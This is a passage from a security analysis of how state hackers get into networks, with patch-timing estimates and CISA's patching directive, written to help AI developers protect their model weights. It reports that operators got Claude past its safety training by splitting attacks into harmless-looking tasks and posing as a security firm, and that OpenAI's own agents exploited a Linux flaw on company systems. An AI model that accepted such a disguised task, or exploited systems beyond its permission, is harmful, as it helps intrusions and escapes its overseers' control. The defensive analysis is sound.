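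Center 16, a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), mostly doesn't rely on software flaws. According to the NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026), it scans the internet for routers that accept common or default passwords for remote management, then instructs them to send it a copy of their configuration. These routers are working as designed, so there is nothing to patch, but their owners can change the settings at any time.

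The unit also occasionally exploits published flaws, and the agencies name one from 2008 and one from 2018. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian State Hackers Target Vulnerable Routers Worldwide* reports that Cisco first patched the 2018 flaw that year and warned in 2025 that Center 16 was still exploiting it, often on devices Cisco no longer supports. The 2008 flaw affects only unsupported devices, so their owners would have to replace them.

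An FBI notice from August 2025 says that the unit has been breaking into network devices for more than a decade. The agencies do not say how long it typically stays in each one. It steals configuration files, which describe a network and may contain badly protected passwords. Though its methods are simple and these thefts modest, the UK and the EU hold the same unit responsible for attacks on Poland's energy infrastructure in late 2025, which the UK says could have left 500,000 people without electricity.

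Chinese groups use old flaws too. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (October 2026) lists eight flaws, the oldest from 2014 and the newest from 2023. The hackers, supported by a company called Integrity Technology Group, scanned for vulnerable machines automatically, guessed passwords on Exchange servers, and stole emails and login details.

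Google's view of the defence industry is quite different, and it is the best reason not to conclude that states mainly use published flaws. In February 2026 the company's threat analysts published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base*. As The Hacker News (2026) summarises it, the report has four themes:

- attacks on defence companies whose technology is in use in the Russia-Ukraine war
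- direct approaches to employees, and abuse of the hiring process, by North Korean and Iranian groups
- entry through edge devices by China-linked groups
- risks from suppliers, following breaches in manufacturing.

China-linked groups are the most active threat to the defence industry by volume, according to a passage quoted in *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies* (Phillips, 2026).

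Many of those break-ins through edge devices happened before a patch existed. Security.NL's *Google*, a Dutch news item, reports that Google counted 31 zero-days in edge devices that China-linked groups used for espionage from 2021 to 2025. The flaws were in products from ten makers, and the targets included aviation, defence and telecoms. Edge devices suit spies because they often cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, so break-ins are unlikely to be detected.

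Google and the NSA's partners may both be right, because they watched different groups. A group that breaks into thousands of routers has less reason to use a secret exploit than one trying to break into a particular company.

Some flaws become public before users can install a fix. *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit* (Martin, 2026) describes attacks in August and September 2026 on targets including US defence contractors. At least four groups, most of them linked to Chinese state intelligence, used the same kit to exploit Google's Chrome browser. The underlying flaw had already been fixed in Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built. Anyone can read the repaired code in Chromium, but a contractor cannot install the fix until it reaches Chrome. Until then, a company that watches only for official updates would not know that it was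 exposed.

### Stolen passwords at a chip maker

By contrast, the published account of how the intrusion at NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars, phones and bank cards, began mentions no software flaw. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported the intrusion in November 2023 and attributed it to Chimera, a group of Chinese hackers.

The hackers started with NXP employees' login details from earlier leaks at other online services and tried passwords until some worked. NXP had a second login step that sent codes to employees' phones, and the hackers got round it by changing the phone numbers on file. No patch would have helped, but physical security keys, which do not depend on a phone number, might have.

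The hackers were in NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020. Every few weeks they checked for new data, packed it into encrypted archives and sent it to ordinary cloud storage services. NXP found out only because the same group had broken into the airline Transavia, where investigators noticed connections to NXP.

The hackers took chip designs and emails from NXP, though how much is unclear. NXP said the theft did it no material damage because the designs were too complex to copy easily. That argument offers an AI developer little reassurance, because stolen weights are ready to use, without the factory a thief would need to make chips from a stolen design.

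### The cases compared

| Case | Main way in | Flaw public and fixable then? | Stay | Taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian hackers at cleared contractors, 2020–22 | Passwords, deceptive emails, published flaws | Mostly yes, where they used a flaw | At least six months in some networks | Emails and unclassified documents |
| Defence company with Exchange server, 2021–22 | Unknown; Exchange flaws used later | Not at entry; patch came out around the time of the later attack | One year | Contract information and other sensitive files |
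| Aeronautical organisation, 2023 | Flaws in Zoho program and Fortinet firewall | Yes, for about two months | At least two months | Unknown |
| Chinese hackers in routers, since 2021 | Published flaws in edge devices, as far as known | Yes, as far as known | Long-term | Customer data, traffic, passwords |
| FSB Center 16, over a decade | Default router settings, sometimes old flaws | Yes, or the device needed replacing | Not stated | Router configurations |
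| China-linked groups in Google's count, 2021–25 | Zero-days in edge devices | No | Varies | Varies |
| NXP, 2017–20 | Stolen and guessed passwords | No flaw reported | Over two years | Chip designs and emails |

Of the seven cases in the table, only the aeronautical break-in and the Chinese router campaign relied mainly on flaws that the owner could have patched. Two in seven is not a meaningful rate, because some rows describe one company and others describe hundreds of devices in dozens of countries. But the table does not support the common claim that state hackers nearly always get in through unpatched software. It is consistent with Di Tizio and colleagues' finding that a company that updated promptly would still have had a substantial chance of a break-in.

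Hackers also use known flaws after they gain access. In the Exchange case, they used them to gain more ways back in. Among the Russian cases, hackers with a stolen login used them to turn an ordinary account into control of a server. An AI developer that patches only the machines facing the internet would still be vulnerable to both uses.

Poor upkeep, broadly defined, accounts for many more of the recorded intrusions than missing patches do. Default router passwords, former contractors' accounts that still work and firewalls that allow all outbound traffic are problems that owners could have fixed for free. An AI developer would want to know about them as urgently as about an unpatched server, though they are easier to overlook because they have no CVE numbers.

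### What the published record leaves out

Published reports may overstate the share of state intrusions that use known vulnerabilities, because companies and governments can report only the intrusions that someone detected. Defenders know what attacks on a published flaw look like and can search for them, while a zero-day in a firewall may leave hardly any trace. In an invented example, state hackers break into 100 companies, half through published flaws and half through zero-days. If the victims notice 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second, 30 of the 40 known break-ins will involve published flaws. That is three quarters of the known cases, though the true share is half.

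Hackers probably stay inside networks for long periods more often than the published cases suggest. In February 2026 Google and its partners disrupted UNC2814, a Chinese-linked group that had broken into at least 53 organisations in 42 countries. A Google researcher said the group had probably had access to many of them for years, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts UNC2814 GRIDTIDE Campaign After 53 Breaches Across 42 Countries* (2026). The hackers hid their commands in Google Sheets, where they looked like normal office traffic. Google had tracked the group since 2017 and was still investigating how it usually got in, although it had previously attacked web servers and edge devices.

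The agencies also choose which cases to publish. Advisories are meant to get readers to act, so a case that leads to advice such as patching software or turning on multifactor authentication is more likely to be published than one in which an intelligence service bribed an engineer. Some cases stay secret because publishing them would reveal how the government learned of them. Advisories rarely mention companies that hackers tried and failed to enter, so they can't be used to work out how likely an attack is to succeed.

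Because of these gaps, the record probably overstates the share of state intrusions that depend on published flaws, so fixing all of those flaws would protect a developer's model weights less than a reader of the advisories might expect. The record also understates how often states get in by any method.

In the aeronautical case, CISA's specialists worked on the network for about three months and still could not say whether anything had been stolen. If a similar intrusion happened at an AI company with similar logging, the company could truthfully announce that it had found no evidence of access to its weights even if a foreign service had them. The same announcement could be much stronger evidence that the weights were safe if the company logged every read of the weights file and kept the logs on a machine the intruder could not reach.

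### From office files to weights

The evidence from contractors applies very well to the first two steps of a theft from an AI developer, getting in and moving through the network, but much less well to reaching the weights and copying them out.

Intruders get in through flaws in products that AI developers also buy, such as Fortinet firewalls and Cisco routers. A developer may also be exposed through another organisation's router, because the Chinese hackers reached their targets through devices belonging to organisations that did not interest them. They moved through trusted links, such as the private connections between a network provider and its customers. An AI developer that leases data centres and network lines has many such links, and it cannot patch the equipment at the other end.

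The second step transfers nearly as well to AI developers. The intruders at the aeronautical organisation went from one web server to the organisation's administrator logins in less than a day, using standard tools against standard Windows machines. AI developers use more Linux servers and cloud services, but the Russian hackers were also skilled at working in the cloud. Their use of the global administrator's login would concern a developer that keeps checkpoints in cloud storage, because whoever controls the right administrator account may be able to grant access to the storage without exploiting a vulnerability.

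Reaching the weights is a different problem from breaking into an ordinary network. The agencies describe the theft of unclassified material from cleared contractors' ordinary networks, where hundreds of employees need to read the same documents. Contractors keep classified work on separate systems. Perhaps the separation worked, or perhaps the hackers found enough on the ordinary network and did not try to go further. They may also have reached the separate systems without the agencies saying so publicly. The advisory therefore does not show how well a separated network resists state hackers.

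How far the contractors' experience applies to AI developers depends largely on whether model weights are stored more like office files or more like data on a classified network. Weights cannot simply be locked away, because the model has to run on servers that answer customers' requests and researchers need to work with it every day. Copies made for experiments may also end up in shared storage, like the stray checkpoint in the Merrow example, where they are in the same position as the contract documents that hackers gathered from shared drives in three days. But few people need the file itself, so a developer can bring its weights much closer to the protection of a classified network by keeping them on servers without email or web browsers and having staff use the model through the kind of interface that RAND asks for at SL3.

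NXP is the best comparison at this step. Chip designs, like model weights, are a company's most valuable technical property, and engineers have to work with them daily. The hackers reached the designs through employees' accounts, with no reported software flaw. But the intrusion ended in early 2020, when NXP was an established chip company with no particular reason to think it was a foreign intelligence service's top target, whereas a frontier developer in 2026 has had plenty of warning.

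The last step differs mostly because of size. None of these seven accounts describes the theft of a single file of several terabytes. In the Exchange case, the hackers split files into pieces of about 3 megabytes. A 5.6-terabyte model, the size of Kimi K3 in a common format, would come to almost 1.9 million such pieces. Whether copying them all out is practical depends on how long the intruder can stay. The same hackers spent about 80 days copying out the company's remaining files. Copying 5.6 terabytes in that time would mean sending 70 gigabytes a day, or about 6.5 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections can upload. A defender looking for unusual traffic might well notice it, but the aeronautical organisation's firewall would have let it through.

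The weights' size therefore protects them much better against an intruder whom the developer finds within days than against one who stays for six months. During those six months, the developer will also save new checkpoints and may finish a new model. The NXP hackers came back every few weeks for whatever was new, and hackers who did the same at an AI company would get one version of the model after another.

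### Are AI developers better defended than contractors?

Frontier AI companies are richer and more modern than the firms in the advisories, which weakens the comparison somewhat. The cleared contractors included small subcontractors with limited security, whereas a leading AI company can hire some of the best security staff in the world. Its network is also only a few years old, so it is unlikely to depend on a router so old that its last serious flaw dates from 2008.

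But being new also has disadvantages. A company that has grown from a few hundred people to several thousand in a few years has had little time to decide who should have access to what, and it adds suppliers and software every month. Some of that software is also new, such as the LiteLLM gateway. Researchers are used to sharing data and models freely and tend to resist controls that slow experiments. Defence contractors have spent decades working with secrets, under government security rules that AI developers mostly do not face.

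The public evidence is too thin to say whether frontier AI developers are better protected on average than defence and industrial firms. Some assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, at least one level short of what RAND thinks a system needs against leading state agencies. The two breaches at Fireworks AI are also a poor guide, since it is a hosting startup and the intruders were apparently criminals. Neither shows how a frontier developer would fare against a state intelligence service that stays in its network for a year.

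States have the motive. ITPro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* (2026) reports that Google's review of the zero-days used in 2025 links some intrusions involving Brickstorm malware to attacks on technology companies. The attackers aimed to steal valuable intellectual property and to develop further zero-day exploits. AI developers have plenty of valuable intellectual property. They may also have material for new exploits, since they now use their models to look for unknown flaws in software, and a list of unfixed flaws would be worth stealing even if the attackers couldn't reach the weights.

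A developer can use these cases to check whether it has the same weaknesses as the victims, even if it does not know how it compares with the average contractor. It can check whether a former contractor's account can still log in anywhere, whether the firewall would stop an unknown server in the data centre from opening a connection to the outside, and whether someone with an administrator's login could delete the logs. The aeronautical organisation could not say where its important data was. Keeping track of important data should be easier for an AI developer, which has to account for only a few kinds of file. If it cannot list every copy of its weights, it is in a position much closer to that of the organisations in the advisories than one would expect from its budget.

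## How long published flaws stay open to attack

The intruders at the aeronautical organisation got in through flaws that the owner had had about two months to fix. An owner who installs a patch within hours leaves state hackers much less time. The exposure window is the time the owner takes to patch a flaw minus the time attackers take to start exploiting it, both counted from the day it becomes public.

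If attackers start using a flaw five days after publication and the owner finishes patching on day 43, the window is 38 days. An owner who finishes on day 3 has no window. If the attackers started seven days before publication, their time to exploit is −7, and the window for the owner who finishes on day 43 is 43 − (−7), or 50 days. That owner could not have patched during the first seven of those days.

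Security companies publish figures for both times every year, but they measure from different starting points and include different flaws, so subtracting one company's figure from another's gives only a rough estimate.

### How many break-ins start with a flaw

Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in just under a third of the cases in two large collections. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review by Google's subsidiary Mandiant, draws on over 500,000 hours of the company's investigations in 2025. Exploits opened 32% of the intrusions it investigated, making them the most common way in for the sixth year running. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), from the telecoms company Verizon, pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. It covers 19,905 breaches in the year to the end of October 2025, leaving out those caused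 by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access. Attackers began with a flaw in 31% of these breaches, up from 20% the year before, and with stolen credentials in 13%.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) instead found that intruders most often got in through valid accounts with weak or missing multifactor authentication, which they used in 43.9% of its investigations. Each security company sees only the victims who hire it or share data with it, so none of these percentages describes companies in general.

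These shares describe state hackers even less well, because criminals after money were behind 88% of the breaches Verizon studied, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The shares also include zero-days. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were all zero-days at first, so some of the attacks in the 32% would have happened even if owners had patched immediately.

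### How soon attackers start

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is a public list of flaws that attackers have used. Rapid7 measured the time from a flaw's publication to its listing for high- and critical-severity flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in a year. The mean was much longer, at 28.5 days, because CISA listed some flaws long after publication. CISA adds a flaw after it has evidence of attacks, so the attacks usually started before the listing.

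Kutscher puts Mandiant's estimate of the mean time to exploit at −7 days. It is the most quoted figure because it is negative. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Mandiant's mean can be negative because it includes flaws that attackers used before a patch existed, and each of those counts as a negative number of days. In an invented example, attackers first used three flaws 30, 20 and 10 days before the patch, and two others 5 and 20 days after it. The mean is −7 days, yet owners had 5 days to patch one of the last two flaws and 20 days to patch the other. If investigators later found that the earliest attack came 330 days before the patch instead of 30, the mean would drop to −67 days, but owners would still have had the same time to patch those two flaws.

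Mandiant's sample is mostly zero-days. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, reports that attackers first used 97 of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 before a patch and 41 after one. A sample like that can easily have a negative mean time-to-exploit even if attackers take weeks to exploit the flaws they learn about from a public notice.

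The −7 therefore mostly reflects how often attackers act before software makers do, and it is a poor guide to flaws that are already public. If a public flaw has no known attacks, its time to exploit can be negative only if someone has already used it unnoticed.

Companies that count a wider range of flaws report much longer gaps between publication and attack. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws added to the company's own list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. About 23% showed evidence of attacks on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. The first evidence came more than a month after publication for 61% of the flaws, and more than four years after for 11%. The security company Flashpoint puts the average gap between disclosure and observed exploitation at 44 days, according to TechRadar's *Forget zero-days*. Flashpoint also found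 that more than 80% of the exploited flaws it tracked over four years were not zero-days.

The time to exploit is falling on nearly every measure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The share of flaws attacked on or before publication day also fell over that period, so more zero-days do not explain the speed-up.

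In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) attribute at least ten of the 90 to Chinese espionage groups. They also think these groups have become better at sharing exploits, because the time between a flaw's publication and its use by many groups is shrinking. If they are right, an AI developer that leaves a published flaw open may soon face several state groups, including some that could not have written the exploit themselves.

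### How long owners take

Organisations are getting slower at fixing flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of their flaws listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2025, compared with 38% in 2024. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, since a 43-day median for all flaws would mean that half were fixed by then. It therefore understates how long flaws typically stay open.

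The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, reports a median of only 9 days from detection to repair (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). That figure counts each flaw on each machine separately, while Verizon's 43 days run until an organisation has fixed the flaw everywhere. A company with 200 affected servers might repair 190 in nine days but take six weeks to repair the last ten, any one of which could let an intruder in.

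Abbasi's data also show that four weeks after CISA added a flaw to its list, 35% of the affected machines were still vulnerable, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9% had no prospect of a fix soon. These may be systems that no one remembers or that cannot be interrupted for a restart, and some, like the gateway in the Merrow example, may have no maker left to supply a patch.

Verizon blames the slowdown on the growing number of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to deal with in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Qualys's customers closed more flaws in 2025 than in any previous year, but the number of cases had grown almost eightfold in four years, to 527 million. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can close the gap. Qualys sells such software, but the numbers suggest that hiring more people to do the same work would not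 be enough.

Some organisations do much better by patching flaws they expect attackers to use, without waiting for CISA to list them. They dealt with 12.1% of the cases that way in 2025. A frontier AI developer ought to be in this group, since it has money, skilled engineers and mostly recent equipment. But it also writes a lot of software with many tools, and Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) ranks development tools first among products by the share of machines left unpatched, followed by virtualisation software, which lets several virtual computers share one machine.

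Even a leading developer can leave a flaw open for about two weeks after it is published. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* reports that OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, with no state involved, used a public Linux flaw inside its environment on 19 July 2026. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) dates the flaw's publication to 4 July.

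### One flaw before and after its patch

The same flaw can be a zero-day for some attackers and a known vulnerability for others. One example is CVE-2025-53770 in Microsoft's SharePoint Server, which many organisations use to store and share documents. The flaw was in how the server rebuilt program objects from data it received, and attackers could combine it with a second flaw in an exploit called ToolShell.

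Help Net Security reports that Mandiant found at least two groups of attackers using the SharePoint flaw before Microsoft released a fix, and three more using it after the patches came out in late July 2025. One group seeking money used the SharePoint flaws to install ransomware.

Before the patches came out in late July, owners could at most reduce their exposure, and only if they had heard about the attacks. After that, how long the flaws stayed open depended on how quickly each owner patched. An organisation that took Verizon's median of 43 days would have finished in the first half of September. Patching on the first day would have kept out the three later groups, unless they had already got in another way. It would not have removed the first two groups if they were already inside.

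Mandiant does not link any of the five groups to a state in this account. It does suspect state involvement in attacks on a flaw from the same year in SAP's NetWeaver business software. Several groups exploited that flaw before SAP patched it in April 2025, and several suspected Chinese espionage groups exploited it afterwards. The later groups needed only to find SAP customers that had not yet installed the patch. In many of the cases Mandiant saw, the intruders then installed web shells, as in the Exchange case.

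### What AI changes

To use a published flaw, an attacker has to understand it, write a working exploit, find machines that have the flaw and break into them. AI models can now help with all four.

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, for espionage. The company has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about thirty targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets and built a system around Claude. They got past its safety training by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and telling it that it worked for a security firm. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code and collected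 passwords. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack.

Few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also made up some passwords and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Even if most attempts fail, a team that can try thirty targets at once may reach an unpatched server while its owner is still testing the fix.

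A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered eight more months of such cases. The case most clearly linked to a state involved the Russian group described earlier, which rewrote its malware automatically. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group got in mainly by tricking people into approving a login rather than by exploiting software flaws, though AI saved it a lot of labour.

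The case most relevant to exploit speed involves Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. Anthropic calls their work espionage but does not name a state sponsor. They set up Claude to examine the software of network and security devices around the clock, guess at possible flaws, write exploits and test them on copies in a lab. One such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Another mapped systems exposed to the internet and checked them against known vulnerabilities. A similar process could presumably turn a newly published flaw into a working exploit, since attackers can learn roughly where to look from the public notice.

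Anthropic writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen credentials, unpatched edge devices and phishing, but needed fewer people and less time. A Russian-speaking criminal who had found one way into an AI company tried it on about thirty others in roughly four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but did not get it.

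Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Verizon and Anthropic examined 793 people and groups that Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. In a practitioner's blog post, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, jcmunera (2026) reports that Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of them as a high or critical risk. For the typical technique these people and groups asked about, 55 malware programs already did the same job. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. VulnCheck's researchers found that attackers had so far used only about 1% of the flaws discovered with AI. One of the researchers thinks AI currently helps defenders more, because software makers can find flaws before attackers do.

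Most of this reassuring evidence comes from 2025 or the first half of 2026, and AI models have improved quickly since. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, so a state service running an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in the company's records. AI-assisted discovery may also create more work for owners even if attackers never use most of the flaws, because each new flaw needs a patch that someone has to install.

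### The chance that a flaw is open today

A simple formula turns patching speed into a probability. Assume that an organisation has 16 relevant flaws a year, the median in Verizon's sample, that they appear at random times, and that attackers can exploit each one from the day of publication. If the organisation takes T days to fix each flaw, the average number open at any moment is 16 × T / 365. For events that occur at random, the chance that none is open is e (about 2.718) raised to minus that average. So the chance that at least one is open on a given day is:

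1 − exp(−16 × T / 365)

| Days to patch | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 7 | 0.31 | 26% |
| 14 | 0.61 | 46% |
| 43 | 1.88 | 85% |

A hacker who tries on a random day will probably find an unpatched flaw if the organisation patches at Verizon's median speed, but probably not if it patches in three days. The organisation would have to patch within about 28 hours to push the chance of finding one below 5%.

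Every assumption behind the table is wrong to some degree, and the errors do not all go in the same direction.

The count of 16 relevant flaws a year includes some on machines that an outsider cannot reach. If only four of the 16 affect systems facing the internet, the chance that at least one is unpatched at a given time is 38% when patching takes 43 days and 3% when it takes three. The count may also be too low, because CISA lists only flaws with evidence of attacks, and a state may exploit a published flaw that is not on the list. If AI doubles the number of relevant flaws to 32 a year, the chance with three-day patching rises from 12% to 23%, and the organisation would have to patch twice as fast to get back to 12%.

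Assuming that flaws are exploitable from day 0 is too pessimistic for many published flaws and too optimistic for zero-days. If attackers need five days, an organisation that patches in three is never exposed, while one that takes 43 days still has an 81% chance of having a flaw open. If four of the 16 flaws are open to attack for a week before publication, the three-day organisation's chance rises to 19%, and most of the increase is beyond its control. The slow organisation's chance barely changes.

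Software makers often publish flaws in batches, as Microsoft did with the four Exchange flaws in March 2021. If the 16 flaws come out in four batches of four instead of separately at random times, and each stays open for 43 days, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment falls to 38%. But a hacker who arrives while a batch is open has four flaws to choose from.

Assuming that every flaw takes the same time to patch causes the most error. The average number of open flaws depends on the mean time to patch, and a median hides the flaws that stay open for months. Take an organisation that fixes 15 of its 16 flaws within three days and forgets the other for a year. Its median is still three days, but its chance of having a flaw open on a given day is 67%, not the 12% it would be if every flaw took three days. In 9% of Abbasi's cases no fix was in sight, which suggests that forgotten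 machines are common. Readers can therefore learn little about an AI developer's exposure from a fast median unless the developer also gives the patching time for its slowest machines.

Attackers often leave an open flaw alone, and even a successful break-in through one gives them only a foothold. Verizon found that the likelihood of further attacks on an exploited flaw halves by about 30 days, again by 90 days, and again by about nine months, according to jcmunera. This decline is a good reason to fix recently attacked flaws first, but it is an average over all attackers. Russia's Center 16 still uses flaws from 2008 and 2018, so a developer that expects state hackers cannot ignore an old flaw just because criminals have lost interest.

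The table also assumes that a hacker checks for open flaws only once, but a state that wants one company's model can keep checking. If the company patches every flaw in three days, there is a 76% chance that at least one is open at some point in a 30-day month. Over a year, at least one flaw is open on about 45 days. The hackers would need a working exploit before the company patches the flaw, so this is where writing exploits faster with AI would help them most. They would need to get in only once, since espionage intruders stayed in the networks Mandiant investigated for a median of 122 days.

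## Patching the systems around the weights and finding earlier intruders

By the estimate above, a developer that fixes every relevant flaw within three days still has at least one open on about 45 days a year. Better patching shortens that time, but it does not remove an intruder who got in on one of those days or who used a zero-day before a patch existed. So whenever a developer fixes a flaw that attackers have used, it also has to find out whether anyone got in through it first.

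### The patching routine

Patching starts with an inventory, which has to cover software components as well as machines, because anything left out may go unpatched. MeriTalk reported that in October 2026 US agencies had to work out which of their products were affected by vulnerable PHP code, since many applications and hosting services contain PHP. They also had to coordinate with contractors and check that updates reached the systems running the code. Travis Rosiek of the security company Rubrik told the outlet that organisations also need to know who is responsible for patching each system. An AI developer's inventory would include its GPU servers, the software that schedules training jobs, the firewalls, and any equipment that a supplier maintains.

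Staff then need a rule for what to fix first. CISA published one in June 2026, and any company can use it for free.

Administrators test a patch on one representative machine, then on a small group, before installing it everywhere. They keep the old version in case they need to go back. On a GPU server, the test should include a short training job, because a new kernel (the core of the operating system) may not work with the GPU driver software.

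A program that is already running when an update is installed keeps using the old code until it restarts. MeriTalk reports that the security company CrowdStrike advised PHP users to restart their web servers after the update and to rebuild their container images, which are packaged programs from which a company can start hundreds of identical copies. If administrators patch only the running copies, the next copy they start from the image will have the old flaw.

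Where no fix exists, the owner needs a stopgap. On a Saturday in September 2026, security teams got urgent phone calls telling them to disconnect their Citrix NetScaler servers, which handle remote users' logins. Attackers were exploiting two flaws that Citrix had not yet disclosed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Citrix urges immediate upgrades of NetScaler amid widespread exploitation attempts*. Citrix published its security bulletin the next day. More than 20,000 of the servers were reachable from the internet. One of the flaws worked only if a particular protocol was switched on, so an owner who did not need the protocol could have switched it off. To act on the calls before the bulletin came out, an owner needed staff available on a Saturday.

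Stopgaps can also fail. In early 2024 a suspected Chinese espionage group got around a temporary protection for Ivanti's VPN gateways, according to Google Cloud. An owner who relies on a stopgap should still install the patch as soon as it comes out.

The routine also includes replacing devices that their makers no longer support. This is easier if the inventory lists when support for each device ends and someone orders the replacement before then. Some of these devices are no longer needed, such as an old gateway that nobody switched off.

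Finally, the owner needs to confirm that the patch is in place. In January 2026 Ivanti released patches for two zero-days in Endpoint Manager Mobile (EPMM), its product for managing a company's phones. Upgrading to another version removed the patches, and the owner had to install them again, according to The Hacker News' *Two Ivanti EPMM Zero-Day RCE Flaws Actively Exploited, Security Updates Released* (2026). A company that patched in January and upgraded in February could have reopened both flaws while its records still showed them as fixed. The only reliable check is to inspect what the machine is running, and to do so again after every upgrade.

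### CISA's rule for ranking flaws

The US government's current patching rule is CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive that federal agencies must follow. CISA issued it on 10 June, arguing that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. The directive told agencies to deal quickly with the most dangerous flaws and put off the rest.

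For each flaw, an agency answers four questions. The definitions here come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide by a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University:

- **Public exposure.** Can people without a login, or people the owner does not trust, reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **KEV listing.** Is the flaw in CISA's KEV catalogue?
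- **Automation.** Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to running the exploit?
- **Control gained.** Does the exploit give total control of the vulnerable software, or disclose everything on the system? Anything less counts as partial.

The sixteen combinations of answers lead to these deadlines:

| Exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline if in KEV | Deadline if not in KEV |
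|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and triage | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and triage | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days and triage | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

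"Triage" means forensic triage, a quick investigation of whether someone has already broken into the machine. Agencies have to do it in only three of the sixteen cases, all involving a KEV flaw that gives an attacker total control. A flaw with no known attacks never requires triage, though it can still have a three-day deadline if it is on an exposed machine and an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control.

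ExecutiveGov reports that the directive replaced two earlier ones. BOD 19-02 covered systems accessible from the internet. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, from 2021, set up the KEV catalogue. It applied the same deadline to every flaw in the catalogue, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), so a flaw in an isolated test machine had to be fixed as quickly as one in a firewall.

CISA publishes answers to every question except the one about exposure, which depends on each agency's own network. But when the directive came out, CISA had assessed automation and control for only 45.8% of CVEs, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells the missing assessments.

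A three-day deadline usually allows more than three days to patch, because the count for flaws in the catalogue has started when CISA lists them. CISA listed two of the PHP flaws on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October, eight days after the patch was released. A developer that expects state hackers would do better to start counting on the day of the patch.

The law firm Wiley Rein nevertheless thinks the deadlines are "bordering on unrealistic". Its alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) also points out that CISA did not explain what to do about flaws that attackers use before they reach the catalogue, or about flaws without a patch. Both omissions matter a good deal for AI developers, because a state that has a zero-day, or is quick to exploit a published flaw, will be attacking before the flaw is catalogued or patched.

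### Whom the rules bind

The directive binds civilian federal agencies but does not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. It binds contractors only if their contracts require it. CISA told agencies to review those contracts, so more companies may have to meet the deadlines, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. CISA (2026) also recommended the approach to any organisation that wants better security. Agencies had until 7 August to change their policies and have to meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026, although CISA was already setting deadlines under the directive in the autumn.

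FedRAMP, the government programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, extends similar rules to cloud companies. Six days after CISA's directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that its new vulnerability rules would become mandatory on 7 December 2026, about six months earlier than planned. Companies that need more time can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 if they follow a correction plan, and the agencies that use their service will be told of the plan. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that does not comply.

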